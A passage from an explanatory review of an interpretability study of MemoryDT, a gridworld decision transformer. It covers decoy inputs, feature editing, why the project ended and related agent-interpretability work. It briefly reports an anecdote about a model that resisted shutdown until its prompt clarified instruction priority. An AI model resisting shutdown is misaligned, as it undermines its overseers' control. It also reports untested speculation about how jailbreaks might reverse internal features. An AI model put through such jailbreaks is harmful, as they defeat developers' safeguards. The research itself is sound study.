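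This is the best evidence in the study that the feature matters to the model's choice. Changing one direction in one observation is enough to move the logit difference much as a change of instruction would. The result does not show that v is exactly the direction the later layers use, because an edit along v would still work, though less strongly, if they used a different direction that overlaps with v. Bloom and Bailey left open how their directions compare with the ones that have the greatest causal effect.

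Bloom and Bailey also concluded that the decoys work entirely through this feature. The similar curves are evidence against a large effect by any other means, because such an effect would usually make the decoys' logit difference differ from that of a direct edit with the same feature value. But they judged the similarity by eye from the plots, and each case had only five versions of the first observation to compare.

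A direct test would add the decoys while holding the feature fixed. If d is the sum of the decoys' vectors, the edited embedding would be

O″ = O + d − (v · d) v

This removes only the decoys' contribution along v. If the logit difference returned to its original value, the decoys' effect would depend on v. If it still moved, at least part of their effect would not depend on v.

The decoys also worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same data. Two decoys together came closer to the effect of a real swap than they did in MemoryDT, and sometimes exceeded it. Single decoys again had uneven effects, and the key at (0,5) again had more effect than the key at (4,2) in the case described above.

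Bloom and Bailey took the transfer as a sign that the decoys depend on a meaningful property of the data rather than a quirk of one network. They also said the transfer was unsurprising because the models are so similar. They transferred the objects but not the vector v, so the result doesn't show that the second model represents the instruction in the same way.

### Where reversing the feature does not reverse the turn

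Changing the sign of the instruction feature often reversed MemoryDT's preferred turn, but not in the "Key-Ball" target arrangement with an RTG of 0.892. Bloom and Bailey concluded that the model does not fully implement A XOR B, the rule for the correct turn.

The exception is probably the look-back layout, which has the key on the left. "Key-Ball" describes the same arrangement if it names the left target first. At a high RTG, the model departs from its routine only in the look-back layout, so swapping the instruction should reverse the turn when the ball is on the left. The failure should therefore occur when the key is on the left.

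If Bloom swapped the RTG labels, the patching results in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* fit this too, because the model favoured a right turn with either instruction. Bloom and Bailey don't make the connection, and they left the failure for future work.

Those results also show how a high restored logit difference can coexist with an unchanged choice. Suppose the instruction is a ball, with a logit difference of −8.275, and two decoy keys restore 0.9 of the gap between that and the −0.066 for a real key:

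−8.275 + 0.9 × (−0.066 + 8.275) ≈ −0.89

The model would still prefer to turn right. The decoys would have had most of the effect of a real swap, but a real swap doesn't reverse the turn here either.

The shape of the response also varied between cases. The curve was almost S-shaped when the instruction was a ball, the targets were "Ball-Key" and the RTG was 0.892. It may have been a straight line when the instruction was a key, the targets were "Key-Ball" and the RTG was 0. Bloom and Bailey thought this might point to different mechanisms. A single mechanism working over different ranges might also explain it, since the middle of an S-shaped curve is close to a straight line.

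### Adversarial inputs and steering

An adversarial input is one designed to fool a model, and the decoys are a simple example. Some researchers have claimed that networks that are easier to interpret are also harder to fool, and vice versa. MemoryDT is easy to fool, so on this view it should be hard to interpret.

Bloom and Bailey argue that the model detects the instruction by a simple, coherent method, which works well in ordinary games but which the decoys exploit. To resist the decoys, the model would need more complicated circuits, which would be harder to interpret. Bloom and Bailey regard this as weak support for the idea that interpretability and robustness don't always increase together. The example is limited because they had interpreted only the model's input vectors, not the circuits that turn the instruction feature into a choice.

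They also speculated about jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. One known technique, getting the model to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase, might work by reversing an antipodal feature. Jailbreaks that tell a story might reverse one more gradually, by adding many weak contributions. Bloom and Bailey wondered whether twenty weak decoys could reverse MemoryDT's instruction feature, as two strong ones had. They did not report testing any of these ideas.

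Bloom and Bailey's suggestions about steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its output, are also untested. They proposed that antipodal features might explain why adding the difference between two vectors had worked better than adding one alone. In the invented example, adding a ball's −1.0 to a key's +1.0 only cancels the feature, while adding the difference between ball and key, −2.0, reverses it to −1.0. They also suggested that steering vectors need scaling because the same feature occurs at different strengths in different activations.

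A reader supposed that direct intervention on features would work much the same way in larger models. Bloom replied that he was not so sure, because features there may not be perpendicular and some may occupy subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions.

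## Why the project ended and what the authors said they learned

Within weeks of the October 2023 post, Bloom had put aside the planned circuit analysis and started on a different technique. He and Bailey later wrote accounts that explain why. These accounts are valuable because only Bloom and Bailey know what the project tried and left unpublished, but both were explaining the outcome in hindsight, and Bloom was also reporting to his funders.

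### Bloom's progress report

Bloom posted his report on Manifund in about January 2024. The report refers back to the October post, and his next comment on the site announced a set of models that he released on 2 February 2024. When he posted the report, he had spent two months on the new technique, so he must have switched to it in about November.

Bloom divided interpretability into two tasks. Algorithm identification, the aim of circuit-finding, means tracing the steps by which a network turns its input into its output. Ontology identification means working out which variables inside the network represent which things in its environment. Finding the instruction feature was ontology identification. Bloom reported only negative results on algorithm identification, which would have included explaining how MemoryDT combines the instruction with the targets.

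He didn't describe the negative results. A negative result could mean that no small set of components accounted for a behaviour, which would be evidence about MemoryDT. It could also mean that a hypothesis about a circuit failed when he tested it, which would be evidence only about that hypothesis.

Bloom gave two reasons for the difficulty. He had taken his expectations about superposition from earlier research, and some of them were wrong. In that research's toy models, superposition occurs when a network has more features than dimensions, but MemoryDT showed it despite having more than enough dimensions. He thought the October results and newer research helped to explain this, but he didn't say how. The clustering in the embeddings suggests one explanation. If features that call for the same action move closer together during training, they will share dimensions however many the network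 has.

His other reason, which he found less interesting, was that the model spreads its processing over many components. This makes patching results much harder to interpret. If ten heads each carry a tenth of the information about the instruction, restoring one may change the logit difference by only about a tenth, making it hard to tell a real contributor from a component with a minor side effect.

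How widely a model spreads its processing depends partly on its training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after transformers received extra training to make their attention sparser, explaining 90% of a model's prediction took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. MemoryDT might have been easier to analyse after different training, although nobody seems to have tried it.

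Circuit-finding has also become less laborious. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, gives a short history of the methods. Researchers began by patching activations by hand. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automated the search through a network's components and connections. Attribution patching then made the search cheaper by using gradients to estimate what each patch would do:

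estimated effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂(logit difference)/∂a

Here a is a component's activation, and the gradient comes from the corrupt run. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component. MemoryDT is small enough that compute was probably never the main obstacle, and a faster search doesn't make a diffuse circuit easier to understand.

### The bet on small models

Bloom did not feel he could claim the work had "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability. He thought this was partly because the project had relied heavily on the assumption that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. A small transformer playing a known game would have been a good place to develop methods if researchers had been unable to make progress on language models directly, but by late 2023 they seemed to be making progress.

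Bloom had meanwhile tried his approach on a language model, GPT-J. He and Matthew Watkins found directions in its token embeddings that represent the letters in a word. When they deleted a letter from a token's representation, the model predicted later letters from the same word. Bloom took this as a warning that finding a concept in a model may not be enough to predict the effect of changing that concept. Neither the post on this work nor the one on MemoryDT was especially popular on the forum LessWrong. Some researchers liked the work but thought its slow progress was a sign that Bloom might need to change direction.

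Charlie Steiner had doubts about such a small model. Bloom replied that he expected the procedure to stay mostly the same in larger models, but with more features, more complicated circuits and a much less familiar training distribution.

Of these differences, the training data may be the hardest to overcome, because nobody knows a large language model's training text as well as Bloom and Bailey knew MemoryDT's gridworld. They could interpret a cluster of key vectors because they knew where the agent must be standing when it sees a key at each square.

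Bloom's reply also weakened the case for the bet. He wrote that finding features in language models with sparse autoencoders seemed "highly tractable", which left less need for a simpler model to stand in for them. He still argued that researchers should first understand some simple models very well so they could be more confident when studying larger ones, but MemoryDT could have served that purpose only if someone had finished analyzing it.

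Later experience gives Steiner's doubt some support. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts how strategies that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Its author trained agents in a 9 by 7 gridworld and used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations, to show that one agent was tracking the other's hidden intent. The same pipeline failed on Overcooked, a more complicated cooperative game, because the architectures didn't match, which leaves open whether the Overcooked agents represent intent.

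### The move to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activation vector x as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. In a standard version,

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

and training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most entries of f to zero. Each column of W₂ is then a candidate feature.

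Bloom and Bailey had found the instruction feature by sorting vectors into groups and interpreting the groups with their knowledge of the game. They expected this method to fail on a language model, where only the largest feature in each vector would determine which vectors looked alike. A sparse autoencoder produces candidate features without this sorting, which helps explain its appeal to Bloom. He thought sparse autoencoders were to neural networks roughly what DNA sequencing is to cell biology.

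After checking with his main funders, Bloom built a library for training autoencoders and used it mostly on GPT-2 Small, under the supervision of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. He asked whether the autoencoders capture all the information they should, and whether they systematically misrepresent any of it. They did lose some information, because the model performed worse when their reconstructions replaced its activations. They might also misrepresent information, because a method that favours few active features may not find the ones the network uses.

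Bloom later helped answer the second question, and the answer was discouraging. He and Nanda co-wrote, with others, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which appears in Shallow Review's research list *Sparse Coding*. ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists another of his papers, from 2025, on how these autoencoders split and absorb features.

Nanda had lowered his expectations for interpretability by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him. As Wiblin summarises it, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead" and saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Sparse autoencoders had not lived up to early hopes, and simple probes had outperformed more elaborate techniques. Nanda still thought interpretability would be useful as one safeguard among several.

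These disappointments complicate Bloom's explanation of why the gridworld work had mattered so little. In January 2024 he thought language models had proved easier to interpret than the project had assumed, but by mid-2025 they looked harder again. This doesn't show that the project's bet was sound, because the bet also required findings from small models to carry over to large ones, and the difficulties with language models are no evidence that such findings do.

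The change of direction produced widely used tools. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* presents Bloom's grant as one of its early successes, citing his software library SAE Lens and his work with DeepMind on Gemma Scope. Manifund was raising money for more grants when it wrote this, and neither example concerns gridworld agents. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

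### Bailey's part

Bailey, who left nearly all the analysis to Bloom, describes the collaboration as a poor fit at first. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* recounts a two-week sprint that convinced Bailey that interpretability was the wrong work. By then Bailey had accepted six months of funding to do it.

Bloom and Bailey had planned to work together in Australia, but Bloom moved to the UK. Bailey struggled with the software at first, then with putting in the hours, and thought this was a general productivity problem. Bailey later concluded that the real trouble was not knowing how to start. Bailey had also been reluctant to ask Bloom for more context, assuming that a smarter person wouldn't need it.

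They eventually settled on Bailey doing the engineering tasks that Bloom wanted done but kept putting off. Bailey explains this by comparative advantage. If Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research and twice as productive at engineering, a week of engineering by Bailey saves Bloom half a week. Bloom can do as much research in that time as Bailey would in two and a half weeks, so the project gains more than if Bailey had spent the week on research. On a personal *Research* page, Bailey also mentions helping to clarify concepts in the post.

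This arrangement in effect left the project with one analyst, which may be another reason it progressed slowly. Bailey's name on the October post therefore does not indicate a second, independent analysis.

### Practical lessons

Bloom's most consistent advice was to play the game with the model while watching its internals. He concluded from the one-layer study that "cooperative play with concurrent analysis" could lead to a thorough understanding of a decision transformer. His app for doing this drew on an interface that OpenAI had built to study a game-playing network. In May 2023 he said the app might be by far the best part of the project. He also wanted to build an equivalent for language models, which he would keep private while he considered the consequences of releasing it.

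The app made it easy to find behaviours worth explaining, such as the look-back, but explaining them was harder than it had been in the one-layer model. Nanda's experience still supports starting this way. He told Wiblin about an investigation into why a model had resisted being shut down. His team read the model's written reasoning, hypothesised that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and tested this by changing the prompt. The model stopped resisting once the prompt made the priority clear, so the team didn't need a more elaborate technique.

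In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom welcomed the RTG because varying it could help him find circuits. By *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, he was inclined to drop it for harder games and use behavioural clones, which imitate recorded actions without being given a target reward. He thought clones would be easier to train and more like language models, and he had already trained some that performed well.

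With a behavioral clone, he would have avoided the repeated RTG tokens that made patching awkward. But he would also have lost a useful comparison, because a clone has no RTG input that can be set low to make it fail. Much of the evidence about the look-back comes from comparing the same layout at two RTGs.

The choice of game matters too. Bloom found the "diversity hypothesis" helpful. It holds that interpretable features tend to arise only when the training data is diverse enough. In his obstacle game, the goal was always the same colour and in the same corner, so the model could recognise it in several ways, and he found it harder to tell which one it used. The Memory game separates the instruction from the targets much better, but it has only four layouts and requires memory. *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems for newcomers to the field, recommends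 starting with tasks that need only the current state. Bloom's one-layer project had met that condition, but MemoryDT added memory, more layers and a longer input all at once.

### Later work on agents, mazes and grids

A later experiment shows the effect of training data more clearly. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 Small on a million randomised 4 by 4 grids. One model learned to continue random walks, and two others learned to produce shortest paths. To find out whether a model had built an internal map, they erased its representations of past direction words at successive layers. On loops of four or more steps, the random-walk model failed when they did this in the early layers but reached 100% at layer 8 or later, so by then it had stored its position elsewhere. The shortest-path models recovered only gradually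 and depended on the direction words throughout.

Because MemoryDT learned from an agent that was trying to reach a goal, this result suggests that its representations might be narrow. Its targets fit that expectation, with separate directions for the views from the start and the fork, but its instruction feature works across several viewpoints. Baumgartner and colleagues were left with a gap much like Bloom's. They identified an early mechanism for updating position and a finished map in the later layers, but the computation in between remained "largely a black box".

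Spies, Edwards and colleagues, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2025), used sparse autoencoders and attention analysis to find features that maze-solving transformers use in their decisions. The two methods gave consistent results, and switching features on was easier than suppressing them. The models could handle mazes with more connections than any in training when the researchers activated the extra features directly, but not when they supplied the same mazes as input. In MemoryDT, by contrast, decoys in the input had much the same effect as direct edits, probably because its observation embedding is a plain sum, so adding a decoy already amounts to editing the vector.

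The most complete account of an agent's algorithm is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which explains how a recurrent convolutional network plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. At each square, certain activations encode the direction in which the agent or a box should move from there. The network extends these paths by searching both forwards and backwards, as Thomas Bush and colleagues had argued earlier. It applies the same computation at every square, so an explanation of one square largely covers the rest. Researchers can't take this shortcut with MemoryDT, a transformer that had to learn a separate vector for each object at each position.

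Decision transformers have received less attention. *DT-Circuits* (Sadhumitha S., 2026) is a toolkit for analysing them, with methods including path patching, automated circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders and live tests in MiniGrid. It includes most of the methods that Bloom had planned to use or later adopted, but its project page reports no circuit. Nobody appears to have done further work on MemoryDT itself.
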